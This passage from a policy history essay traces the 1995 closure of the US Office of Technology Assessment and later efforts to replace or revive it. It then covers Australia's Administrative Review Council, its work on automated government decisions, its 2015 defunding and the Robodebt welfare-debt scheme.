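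OTA's supporters replied that it also gave briefings, testimony and interim papers while a study was under way. Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican on the board, offered an example in the House debate. In September 1994 he had asked OTA what it would cost telephone companies to make their new equipment accessible to police wiretaps, because the companies and the FBI disagreed widely about the cost. By the following June he had preliminary results and expected the final report within a month. That was fairly quick for OTA, but Congress had already passed the wiretapping law in 1994, so the study could affect only how the government carried it out.

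But OTA had not become slower by 1995, and its pace had annoyed some members for years without bringing them close to closing it. Its slowness is a good explanation of why Walker, whose committee ought to have valued the office, was indifferent when it was in danger.

The third complaint was bias. Republicans had distrusted OTA since Senator Kennedy's time as chairman of its board. In *Fat City*, a 1980 book about government waste, the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that OTA's studies always matched Kennedy's views. The missile defense papers of the 1980s strengthened the suspicion. *The New Atlantis* argued in 2004 that the most important reason Republicans opposed bringing OTA back was that they believed it had a liberal bias.

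Bias barely came up when the House debated OTA in June 1995, though it could explain the timing, because the party that felt wronged had just taken power. Packard said OTA had done a good job and employed "good, solid professionals". Its most prominent defenders, Houghton, Oxley and Hyde, were Republicans, and Reid, who dismissed it as a luxury, was a Democrat. But politicians do not always state their real motives, and they can easily praise an agency they are about to close, so some of the 204 who voted no may have been acting on an old grievance. Peha also pointed out that Democrats had controlled the House for all of OTA's existence, so the minority was bound to suspect an adviser that worked mostly for the majority's chairmen. Resentment made it easier for Republicans to choose OTA for elimination, but the new majority was also cutting many offices that it had not accused of bias.

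### An easy target

After reading through OTA's archives, Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists concluded in October 2026 that the office had instead closed "because of a lack of demand", since too few members of Congress ever used it. She thinks OTA achieved credibility and legitimacy but never salience. Her conclusion is somewhat more persuasive because her organisation supports a new office, and blaming the closure on hostility to science would suit that cause better.

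The 1972 rules reserved OTA's full assessments largely for committee chairs, so most members of Congress could go through a whole career without commissioning one. The 1994 election made this worse. It replaced the chairs of every committee, and the House Republicans who took over had served only in the minority, without the power to order a study. Low demand therefore helps explain both when OTA was closed and why there was little resistance. *Congressional Quarterly* wrote in February 1995, "OTA has no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill."

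The House votes complicate this account. A majority voted to keep a smaller OTA, and several of the Republicans who spoke for it were chairs who relied on its work. William Clinger, who led the committee on government oversight, said it provided "invaluable information". But support was shallow. That 23 members changed sides in an hour suggests they were unwilling to annoy their leaders over OTA. What Congress did next also fits Goldman's view, since it would probably have kept asking for more studies elsewhere if it had badly missed OTA's advice. According to one analysis that the Congressional Research Service cites, Congress asked the National Academies for more studies after OTA closed, but soon returned to its earlier level of requests.

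The timing makes most sense if OTA's closure was symbolic. The whole bill covered about a tenth of 1 percent of federal spending, so no cut within it could reduce the deficit much. Packard called the bill important "in a symbolic sense" and calculated that the deficit would fall by $133 billion in a year if the rest of the government cut as deeply. The bill also ended the Capitol's flag office, a warehouse, a parking lot and the special funds that ran the House barber shop and beauty shop. Closing OTA was a stronger symbol than these cuts because OTA was an entire agency. On June 21 Packard said the vote would show "whether there is a serious commitment to downsizing our own agencies". Congress defunded the Administrative Conference of the United States, another small advisory body, in the same year.

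The budget figures support this reading. OTA's $22 million would have covered about a ninth of the $200 million that Republican leaders wanted to save, but Packard's bill was already below its limit by more than OTA's full budget. Fazio also pointed out that moving the office from rented space into a federal building would save $2 million a year. If money had been the main concern, Houghton's reduced office would have been a reasonable compromise, but the leadership fought it. In the same bill, they spent some of the savings on an extra $1.5 million for the Library to put its collections online, because Gingrich wanted a "cyber" Congress. Fazio said it was odd to close the one agency that helped members understand such technology.

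The election and the promise to start cuts with Congress itself explain why OTA closed in 1995 rather than 1985, but not why Congress spared the Congressional Budget Office. OTA's small number of users and its reputation for slowness were the main reasons for that difference, and Republican suspicion of its politics contributed. Duplication was the weakest of the five explanations, though the most useful in debate. How much each of the others mattered is a matter of judgment, since nobody has published a survey of why members voted as they did.

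Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, objected on June 21 that voters had asked Congress to do more with less, "not to do more knowing less".

### What GAO took over

Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, doubted that anyone could replace it. He said in Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* that advice from the executive branch or private organisations would reflect their own agendas, as Congress had understood in 1972. GAO was the most plausible replacement because it belonged to Congress and already had access to government programs. In 2000 it set up a small center for technology and engineering. The following year, in a report accompanying their annual funding bill, the House and Senate told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment.

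Congress had not chosen a subject, so three senators asked GAO to examine technologies for controlling the US border. After talking to congressional staff, GAO chose biometrics, which identify people by physical features such as fingerprints. It followed its usual audit procedures but also took a step closer to OTA's method by having the National Academies organise two meetings, where 35 outside experts gave advice, including on privacy and civil liberties. GAO published the result in November 2002.

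The trial led to a modest program at GAO, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, slightly less than one a year. OTA was issuing about 50 publications a year by the mid-1990s. This comparison overstates the difference, because most of OTA's publications were much shorter than a full assessment, but GAO was plainly doing less. It also had fewer resources and, for most of this period, no separate office for technology assessment.

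In 2019 Congress directed GAO to create an office called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. It began with 49 analysts, and GAO announced plans to expand it to 140. That would nearly match the 143 permanent employees Congress had allowed OTA, although assessments are only part of the new office's work.

Technology assessment is in some ways safer inside GAO than in a separate agency. GAO is much larger than OTA was and is useful to nearly every committee, so a party looking for a symbolic cut would find it harder to abolish. But the technology office depends on GAO's budget. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting that budget by nearly half, which would have forced GAO's leaders to choose between assessments and the audits for which Congress mainly values the agency. The final law for fiscal year 2026 left the budget about level. As of 2020, Congress had also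 not written GAO's assessment work into law. The work rested on instructions in the reports that accompany annual funding bills, and a later committee can leave those instructions out.

GAO's growth as a partial replacement for OTA also weakened the argument for reviving it. In 2018 Congress ordered an independent study of whether it needed a separate office for science and technology advice. The National Academy of Public Administration carried out the study and recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding an office for a congressional science adviser. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO's capacity since 2002.

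### Attempts to bring OTA back

Although the 1972 Act is still in force, every attempt to revive OTA has failed.

In July 2004, Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, proposed an amendment to give Congress more scientific analysts and restore some of what it had lost when OTA closed. The House defeated it 115 to 252, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). In 1995, 220 members had voted to keep a smaller OTA. Members were apparently more willing to protect an existing office than to pay for a new one, though many of those voting in 2004 would have been too new to remember how OTA had worked.

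Mark Takano, a California Democrat, led another attempt in June 2018 with six Democratic colleagues. Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reported that their amendment also failed on the House floor. Democrats won the House that autumn, and in 2019 the House passed a funding bill with $6 million for OTA, less than a fifth of the office's last full budget, adjusted for inflation. The final law, which also needed the Senate's agreement, contained no money for OTA.

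The latest attempt is the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, which Takano introduced on October 29, 2026. His cosponsors are Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sean Casten and Bill Foster of Illinois, and Republican Jay Obernolte of California. Beyer's announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), gives their reasons. Takano said Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future". Casten, who knows energy technology well, admitted that he could not judge cybersecurity or genetic engineering with the same confidence, and wondered how many promising technologies Congress had passed over to fund dead ends. Several of the sponsors mentioned AI. Obernolte wanted better advice so that Congress could solve complex problems "without unnecessarily hindering innovation", which may reassure colleagues who share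 the old fear that assessment obstructs it.

The new body would be called the Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes how it would differ from the old one. It would have to answer questions within two weeks, whereas the 1972 Act set no deadline. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups could staff it for up to a year. It would report on emerging trends of national importance and coordinate with GAO and the Research Service to avoid repeating their work.

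Coordination and the two-week deadline respond fairly directly to the 1995 complaints about duplication and slowness. Fast answers might also give ordinary members a reason to use the office, which Goldman thinks OTA lacked. But two weeks, though long enough to summarise what experts already know, is too short for a study like OTA's of missile defense. Scientists on one-year leave would also have to go home before finishing a study as long as most of OTA's. Temporary staff would bring recent knowledge, but the office would need some permanent employees to take on long studies or retain what it had learned from earlier ones.

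The bill's greatest weakness is that it specifies no funding. The most recent request from OTA's supporters was again for $6 million. Even if Congress passed the bill, the office could not open until the appropriations committees agreed to fund it. Congress had about two months left in its session when Takano introduced the bill. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

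## Australia's Administrative Review Council, from creation to closure in 2015

The ARC studied administrative law, the rules on how officials make decisions and how people can challenge them. Its remit did not cover technology as such, but it is a useful comparison with OTA because it was a permanent body that examined whole systems and could only advise, and because a government closed it while its statute stayed in force. *Computer says no* (2017), an article in *The Judicial Review*, places the ARC among the first bodies of its kind to consider the use of computers to automate government decisions.

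### The problem the Kerr Committee saw

In the 1960s, an Australian who thought an official had wrongly refused her a pension or a licence had few good options. She could ask a court for a prerogative writ, an old form of order that compels officials to do their duty or keeps them within their powers. But the court would consider only whether the decision was lawful, so a bad decision stood if the official had followed the law. Specialised tribunals for taxpayers and war veterans could reconsider a decision on its merits, meaning whether it was the right one. But Parliament had created these tribunals one at a time, without a general plan, and they did not cover many decisions. She could also write to her member of Parliament and hope that he would persuade the minister.

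A coalition government of the Liberal and Country parties began to look into this in 1968. It appointed a small committee of lawyers under John Kerr, a federal judge. The committee reported in 1971 and called the lack of merits review "the basic fault of the entire structure". It proposed simpler procedures for going to court, a general tribunal to review decisions on their merits, an ombudsman and a permanent council, among other changes. The reforms that followed became known among lawyers as the "New Administrative Law", as Janina Boughey explains in *50 years after the Kerr Report* (2021).

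The council was meant to find gaps in review that a tribunal would miss, because a tribunal hears only from people who appeal, and only about decisions that Parliament has opened to appeal. Narelle Bedford (2021), in *The Kerr Report's vision for the Administrative Review Council*, quotes the committee's view that the government's discretionary powers were "continuously expanding". Since each new law might give officials another power that nobody could review, the committee wanted a "continuously operating" council, and wanted the government to create it immediately as the first step in building the new system.

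Prime Minister William McMahon was more cautious. In his statement to Parliament, *Report of the Commonwealth Administrative Review Committee* (McMahon, 1971), he praised the report but warned that formal review would make administration slower and more expensive. He also wanted members of Parliament to keep their central role in handling complaints. He set up the Bland Committee, a temporary group of three people, to list the official powers that deserved merits review. The committee finished its work in October 1973, so it could not cover powers that Parliament created later.

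### How the opposition added the council

By 1975 the Labor government's attorney-general, Kep Enderby, had introduced a bill to create the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT). The bill did not provide for an Administrative Review Council. It also gave the tribunal no power to review any existing kind of decision, leaving later laws to grant that power.

The opposition supported the bill but criticized both omissions in the debate of May 14, 1975, recorded in Hansard's *29th Parliament · 1st Session* (1975). John Howard, a Liberal who later became prime minister, called a tribunal without jurisdiction "nothing short of an empty gesture" and considered the proposed council "of particular importance". He argued that the tribunal would be too busy with daily cases to examine its own work, so it needed a separate body to take a longer view. He pointed to a similar council in Britain, which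 the Kerr Committee had judged a success.

Robert Ellicott, another Liberal, had helped write the Kerr report as solicitor-general before he entered Parliament. He wanted the council to include a senior administrator and a parliamentary draftsman, so that people who ran programs and wrote laws would serve alongside those who reviewed decisions. Enderby replied that the government would accept some of the opposition's amendments but not others. In a 2015 piece for the Parliamentary Library, Moira Coombs credits the council's existence to those amendments. The final act also listed decisions the tribunal could review from the start, on matters from tractor subsidies to customs duties.

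The opposition got the council into the law after one government had put off the Kerr Committee's proposal and another had left the council out of its bill. The opposition won power at the end of 1975, and Ellicott, by then attorney-general, opened the ARC's first meeting on December 15, 1976.

### Members, functions and limits

As passed, the act (Federal Register of Legislation, *Administrative Appeals Tribunal 1975*, 1975) gave the president of the AAT, the ombudsman and the chairman of the Law Reform Commission seats on the council by right. The governor-general appointed between three and seven others, who served part-time. Each needed extensive experience of public administration or extensive knowledge of administrative law. By 2015, Coombs found, the president of the Australian Human Rights Commission and the Australian Information Commissioner also had seats, and the council could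 have up to 11 appointed members.

Parliament gave the ARC seven functions in 1975. The main one was to identify the classes of official decisions that no court or tribunal could review, and to recommend whether one should. Others covered the courts' rules for reviewing decisions, tribunals' procedures and how tribunals chose their members for a case. The last was to recommend better procedures so that officials would exercise discretion in a "just and equitable manner". Although most agencies had no software at the time, this wording was broad enough to cover it.

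The ARC was only partly independent. The governor-general could remove an appointed member only for misbehaviour, incapacity or missing three meetings in a row without leave, so a government could not dismiss someone for an awkward report. But terms lasted three years at most, and the government could decline to renew them. The staff were ordinary public servants. The minister had to put the ARC's annual report before Parliament within 15 sitting days of receiving it, which made that report hard to suppress. But the ARC had no secure funding. Coombs notes that its money came from the budget of the Attorney-General's Department, which had sole responsibility for the ARC's spending.

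The ARC could only make recommendations to the minister. It could not suspend a program, overrule a department or decide anyone's appeal. Unlike OTA, it had no right under its act to information from departments, and unlike the AAT, it could not summon witnesses or demand documents. An agency that preferred not to discuss its systems could probably have avoided the ARC's scrutiny.

A clause in the 1975 wording, which later became important, allowed the ARC to keep working for only three months if the number of appointed members fell below three. A government could therefore disable the ARC by no longer appointing members, even though the officials who held seats by right remained in their jobs.

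### Fifty reports

The ARC examined new and existing powers in federal legislation and assessed whether people could seek review of decisions made under them. It did some of this work before laws took effect, a modest form of ex ante review. A missing right of appeal is easier to add while a bill is in draft than after thousands of people have received decisions.

It also carried out larger inquiries and published 50 formal reports, on subjects such as tribunals, the ombudsman, officials' coercive powers and citizens' rights when the government contracts out a service. Fifty reports in less than four decades is slow compared with OTA, but the ARC's members were part-time and had a small staff. The ARC also wrote practical guides, including one for officials on explaining their decisions in writing and another on the conduct of tribunal members.

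It is hard to say how much the ARC's work changed. Bedford, who teaches administrative law at Bond University and once worked in the ARC's secretariat, regards the guides as models of practical leadership. But no government of either party formally responded to the ARC's last major report, a long study of how federal courts review official decisions. Ministers are unlikely to defend an adviser whose reports go unanswered, even if those reports influence the judges and officials who read them.

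### The 2004 report on automated decisions

AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) points out that the Kerr Committee could not have foreseen how far agencies would automate their decisions. By 2003 the ARC was studying the subject. COAT's *Automated assistance in administrative decision-making* summarises an issues paper that discussed "expert systems", specialised programs that help officials do their work. The ARC gave its final report, *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*, to the attorney-general in 2004. It set out 27 best-practice principles for keeping automation consistent with administrative law values.

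The ARC distinguished between systems that make decisions and systems that help officials make them. It thought the first kind were generally suitable only for decisions that involve no discretion. Calculating a benefit set by a legal formula is a good candidate, because two officials who apply the formula correctly to the same facts will reach the same figure, and a computer may do so more reliably. Such systems are poorly suited to deciding whether an applicant is a "fit and proper person", because two conscientious officials could give different weight to an old conviction and lawfully reach different answers.

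The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making*, a guide for agencies that builds on the ARC's report, gives the fullest account of the reasons for keeping people in charge of discretion. Parliament gives officials discretion so that they can avoid unjust results when a rule fits someone's circumstances badly. A power to waive a requirement in cases of hardship is of little use if nobody considers the hardship. Automating discretion also creates a legal risk, because a law may require the decision maker to consider certain matters, and a program with fixed rules will miss any that its designers left out. The ombudsman concedes that discretion has drawbacks, including inconsistent decisions, which automation can reduce.

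Software can still help with decisions of this sort by showing an official the relevant law, breaking a broad question into the factors she should consider and making her record her reasons. The 2019 edition of the ombudsman's guide advises agencies to tell the official expressly when a question calls for her own judgement, and to make sure the system does not constrain her choice.

The line between making a decision and helping an official make it is not always clear. The guide's list of automated systems includes programs that gather facts for a later decision, for example by matching records from different sources. An official may formally make the decision but lack the time or information to question what the program supplied. In that case the program's output has largely determined the decision, even if no discretion was automated. A reviewer who read only the system's design documents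 would miss this, and would need to watch how officials used the system.

The guide also advises that an agency should have clear legal authority for any decision that a computer makes, and that the law should name the office-holder responsible for it. Before using a system, the agency should work out where the process calls for judgement, bring in lawyers as well as programmers, and test whether the rules in the software match the law. Afterwards, it should be able to explain each decision, let people seek review and keep checking the results. These precautions address fairly ordinary failures. Justice Downes, in a 2010 speech that *Computer says no* quotes, listed three: someone enters the wrong data, enters the right data wrongly, or programs the computer incorrectly. He added that the first two are harder to detect without a paper record.

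The ARC's principles were not binding, but they lasted. A working group from several agencies turned them into the first edition of a guide in February 2007. The ombudsman, the information commissioner and the Attorney-General's Department revised the guide in 2019, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) is a further edition. *Use of automated decision-making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department's 2024 public consultation paper on new rules, still listed the ARC's report among its main references.

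The 2019 edition was less firm about discretion than the ARC had been. It presented the ARC's position as the view "at that time" and said the courts had not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion in person. For instance, it left open whether a computer might exercise a discretion that could only benefit the person affected. This was a reasonable account of unsettled law, but it gave agencies more room to automate than the 2004 report had.

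Legislative drafting has followed some of the same ideas. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) instructs drafters of federal laws to nominate a human decision maker in any provision that allows automated decisions. Such laws will usually also require whoever sets up the system to take reasonable steps to ensure that a person could validly have made the same decisions.

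Openness is much weaker. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* describes the information commissioner's office's search of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. The search took place in October 2025, according to GovTechReview's *APS disclosure of automated decision-making could be improved*. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only 17 percent of the agencies disclosed that they used automation, and that for 74 percent the public information did not show whether they did. None had published a policy or guidelines on the subject. The search measured only what agencies disclose, so some may follow the ARC's other principles carefully without saying so, and some may not use their authority at all. It is a poor result that outsiders still cannot tell which, 21 years after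 the ARC's report.

### Closed by budget

The ARC was in trouble long before 2015. In 2002, on its 25th anniversary, the legal scholar Dennis Pearce wrote that it seemed to be "becoming less relevant in the eyes of the government". His evidence, quoted by Bedford, was that ministers had stopped responding to reports and asked for less advice, major agencies were not represented on the council, and seats stayed vacant. Pearce called these "time-honoured methods" of undermining a council. The prime minister at the time was Howard, who had argued for the ARC in 1975. Its last annual report covered 2011–12, when Labor was in power, so the decline cannot be attributed entirely to one side of politics.

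Tony Abbott's coalition government took office in 2013 and started a program called Smaller Government. The government's National Commission of Audit counted nearly 900 government bodies. According to a parliamentary briefing by Philip Hamilton, the commission classed 696 of them as "non-principal", which generally meant councils, boards and committees. In March 2014 it recommended that the Attorney-General's Department absorb the ARC. In May, the Department of Finance's *Delivering smaller more rational government* (2014) announced a reduction of 36 bodies through closures, mergers and transfers into departments.

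A year later, the finance minister, Mathias Cormann, announced that the government would cut 35 more bodies, including the ARC. His press release of May 11, 2015, *Smaller Government*, gave the ARC one sentence, which said the department would perform "any ongoing functions". In the same round of cuts, the government abolished an advisory group for a children's education website and merged a subcommittee on freshwater invertebrate pests into another committee. The Canberra Times' *Abbott's machinery of government may seem smaller but it's not rational* had complained of "an unnerving sense of starting with an answer" in the audit commission's report and an earlier paper of Cormann's. A government looking for bodies to cut was likely to choose the ARC, whatever the quality of its work.

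George Brandis, the attorney-general, explained the decision to a Senate committee in 2016. The government had asked every minister to find savings for the 2014 budget, and his department had suggested abolishing the ARC because other parts of the government could do its law-reform work. He accepted that senators might think it "a relatively small saving", and said he would have liked to fund a full council, as well as more judges and legal aid. The department had an interest in the outcome because it paid for the ARC and would inherit its functions. But it also knew the ARC's work well, so its proposal doesn't prove bad faith.

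It is unclear how much money the closure saved. Bedford writes that the audit commission expected to save $54.2 million over five years by moving the ARC into the department, but that figure almost certainly covers much more. Cormann's release gave $54.2 million as the saving from efficiencies across the attorney-general's portfolio, without a separate figure for the ARC. Coombs also treats the ARC as only one part of the sum, and notes that the department's annual reports never stated what it spent on the council. Nearly $11 million a year would be implausible for part-time members and a small secretariat. If the saving was as small as Brandis implied, his critics had a stronger case than Bedford's figure suggests.

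When Bedford wrote in 2021, Parliament had still not repealed the part of the 1975 act that created the ARC. Bedford quotes lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills, who wrote that the government had tried and failed to change the law, then achieved the same result by "starving [the ARC] of funds". The government withdrew the money and appointed no successors as members' terms expired. Congress also left the statute in place when it defunded OTA, but its members had to vote on OTA by name, three times in the House alone. The ARC had no budget of its own for Parliament to vote on, so the government could close it through decisions inside a department.

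The act still provided for a council and listed its duties. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, argued that the law required the ARC "to exist and operate". Bedford thought the government was arguably failing to perform a continuing legal duty. But all senators could do was question Brandis, who answered that he lacked the money.

### The case against closing it

Critics mainly argued that a department cannot replace an independent council. Alan Robertson, a barrister who later became a federal judge, had made this point in 1999, when he considered whether the department or the Australian Law Reform Commission could do the ARC's work. He thought people on both sides of a dispute with the government would trust the ARC because it was permanent and separate from any department. In 1997 a Senate committee under a Liberal chairman had also recommended keeping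 it "separate and permanent". At the time of the closure, the law professor George Williams told a newspaper that the ARC "may not be glamorous, but it plays an essential role".

Bedford adds that the Law Reform Commission has many other subjects to cover and no duty to train or advise officials. Public servants, however professional, also cannot easily recommend changes their minister does not want. She thinks a standing expert body could spot a problem before the government launches a program, and gives Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, as her example. Justice Susan Kenny predicted in a 2015 book chapter that without an effective ARC there would be "more failures in the administrative law system".

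Most of these critics were lawyers, and several had worked in or with the ARC, so their support for it does not show that the wider public missed it. Brandis was partly right that others could take over some of its work, since the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the department revised the guide on automation in 2019. But updating advice for agencies is easier to hand over than the ARC's main task, which was to search for decisions that nobody could review and tell the minister about them. Bedford wrote in 2021 that nobody was performing the ARC's statutory functions.

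The most useful independent evidence comes from Ian Callinan, a former High Court judge whom the government appointed to review the AAT after its 2015 merger with several other tribunals. His instructions did not mention the ARC, but many of the people he consulted told him that ending it had been "imprudent". In December 2018 he recommended that the government reinstate it under the existing act. The government published his report in July 2019 but had still not publicly responded when Bedford wrote almost two years later.

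## Robodebt and the return of the Council

Brookes points out in *Govt revives 'citizen watchdog' missing in Robodebt* that the federal budget that closed the ARC in May 2015 also introduced a plan to recover welfare overpayments by computer. The plan, which became known as Robodebt, raised debts without a lawful basis against about half a million people. The two decisions came from different departments, and the ARC was already in decline, so the timing does not suggest that ministers wanted to remove a watchdog.

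In 2022 a new Labor government appointed Catherine Holmes to lead a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. She reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints her overview, in which she calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### How Robodebt worked

In Australia's welfare system, the Department of Social Services set policy and the Department of Human Services paid people through Centrelink. Benefits depended on earnings, so recipients with jobs had to report their earnings every fortnight. For years Human Services had compared these reports with the wages that employers declared to the tax office. Each year, staff picked out the 20,000 or so files that looked most likely to contain an overpayment and contacted the recipients. If that did not settle the matter, staff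 asked the employer for details.

Robodebt removed nearly all of that work. A letter told the recipient to go online and explain why her figures differed from the tax office's. If she did not respond or could not produce evidence, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and worked out how much benefit she should have received on that income. It treated anything she had been paid above that amount as a debt and added a 10 percent penalty. The government could then take deductions from her current benefit, seize her tax refund or send in debt collectors.

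Human Services ran pilots in 2015 in which staff did by hand much of what the software would later do. Only about 40 percent of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that the automated version would average the incomes of most people it reached. They did not properly evaluate the pilots. The department released the online system to a small group in July 2016 and fully in September, when it began sending 20,000 letters a week. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. It asked about earnings up to five years old, although it had told people on its own website to keep payslips for six months.

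By January 27, 2017, the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had dealt with. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and ended the scheme in June 2020. *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the scheme had by then raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them, and refunds and cancelled debts together came to A$1.751 billion. A further settlement, approved by the Federal Court in June 2026, brought the total to about A$2.4 billion. In 2015 the government had expected the package of welfare measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

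### The averaging error

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a financial year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13. She reports her income correctly and owes nothing. Her employer tells the tax office only that it paid her A$26,000 that year. The software divides that sum by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

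The size of this false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, she can earn A$100 a fortnight before it falls, and each further dollar costs her 50 cents of benefit. On a fortnightly income of A$1,000, she would be due only A$150. The software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all, and the penalty raises her bill to A$6,435.

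The mistake does not cancel out over the year, because she claimed no benefit in the fortnights she worked, when the software understates her income by A$1,000 each. Averaging is accurate for people whose pay hardly changes, but not for students and casual workers, whose hours vary and who are more likely to need benefits for part of a year. The Social Security Act required officials to use each fortnight's actual income so that people would get help when they were short of money.

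If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers were allowed to give the whole financial year as the period. Recipients who answered honestly could also trigger the error. The website asked them to confirm the employer's name and the total for the period. Those who did were often correct, but the website did not warn them that the system would then average the total.

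### How the checks failed

In late 2014, before the pilots began, Social Services' own lawyers advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not comply. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, approved further work on the plan, including on the legal changes. Eleven days later, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

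Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan had really changed. The necessary bill would have rewritten people's entitlements for past years, and Parliament might well have rejected it. In August 2018 Social Services received another warning, a draft opinion from the law firm Clayton Utz that the law did not permit averaging. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

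Appeals to the AAT should have been a stronger check, because the tribunal could overturn a debt, but Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000 reached it. People first had to go through two internal reviews, one of which the law did not require, and officials often avoided making the final decision that people needed before they could appeal.

The first level of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) questioned averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024). Emilios Kyrou is a judge and now the president of the AAT's successor. The tribunal held first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. The government could have appealed to a second level, which usually published its decisions, but it never appealed against any of the rulings.

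Carney, a law professor, made one of those rulings in March 2017 as a member of the tribunal. He asked the department to answer several questions of law and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, left two questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. He ruled that averaging was unlawful. The department's lawyers saw no grounds to appeal, but the department went on averaging other people's incomes and did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. In May 2018 an official advised against contesting another decision because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Nobody told the department's secretary about the rulings, although the law required the secretary to take account of them.

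The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could look at the scheme as a whole. He did so on his own initiative and reported in April 2017. Social Services sent him a new in-house legal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The department held back the 2014 advice until he pressed for it. Officials then told him, falsely, that they had changed the plan to satisfy the lawyers. He decided not to question the scheme's legality. Human Services staff contributed a good deal to his report, which said the system's rules accurately reflected the law.

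Ministers quoted the ombudsman's report against journalists, academics and a critical Senate committee. The scheme might have been easier to attack if the ombudsman had said nothing. His office raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded it to leave the subject out of its next report. The departments were only partly responsible for this. By Carney's account, Holmes found that the ombudsman had strong powers and failed to use them, in a culture of "keeping in with government".

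The courts ended the scheme after two women took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised that averaging had no legal basis, and Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to avoid a judgment. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agreed that averaged figures could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared in November that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

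This was more than three years after the full launch. Carney contrasts it with a 1977 case about unemployment payments, in which the High Court ruled against the government within months. He notes that the courts could stop Robodebt only because it was illegal. If Parliament had authorised averaging, the scheme would have been just as unfair, but the courts could have done little about it.

### Would the ARC have caught it?

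Brookes quotes Holmes's conclusion that the ARC "could have played an important role in exposing the deficiencies of the scheme". Holmes reasoned that the scheme fell within the ARC's remit, so the council could have monitored the unpublished tribunal decisions, investigated whether Human Services raised debts fairly and reported to the attorney-general. Kyrou goes further and thinks a working council would probably have publicly urged the government to end Robodebt once the tribunal began ruling against it. He now sits on the new ARC, so he has some interest in its reputation, but he also knows how the tribunal works.

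There are good reasons to accept the argument. The president of the AAT sat on the ARC, so the council could learn of rulings that the public could not see. Human Services could keep averaging only while each ruling stayed private between it and one claimant. A report that tribunal members had repeatedly rejected the method would have ended that secrecy, which is what the official who advised against a challenge in 2018 feared.

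But the ARC would probably not have prevented the launch. It had no right to see Cabinet papers or demand information from departments, and even the Cabinet proposal concealed the averaging. It would have had no tribunal rulings to study until people began to appeal. Kyrou thinks even the stronger law of 2024 would have led the tribunal to act only by March 2017, when about 100,000 people had already received averaged debts. An inquiry by a few part-time members would have taken months more. The old law also did not require the tribunal to report patterns of error to the ARC, so someone would have had to notice the pattern and raise it.

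Officials might well have misled the ARC too. They misled the ombudsman, who had a seat on the council and legal powers to obtain information. Other members might have asked harder questions than he did, but his favourable report would have been a strong argument against a second inquiry.

Ministers also received many warnings from elsewhere. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister for human services to explain why averaging produced wrong debts. That summer the newspapers were full of examples, including a report of a young man's suicide. The government, which had counted on the savings, attacked its critics and kept the scheme going. Carney cites research by Jacob Priergaard on why these savings mattered so much to Human Services. The department had to find money for the budget but could not change welfare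 policy, so it could only make services cheaper or compliance stricter. The ARC could not have changed those constraints.

An ARC with more support than it had in 2015 might have shortened Robodebt by a year or more, because the government gave way quickly once it faced a public declaration of the law. It would have been much less likely to stop the scheme before it harmed anyone.

### The 2024 Act

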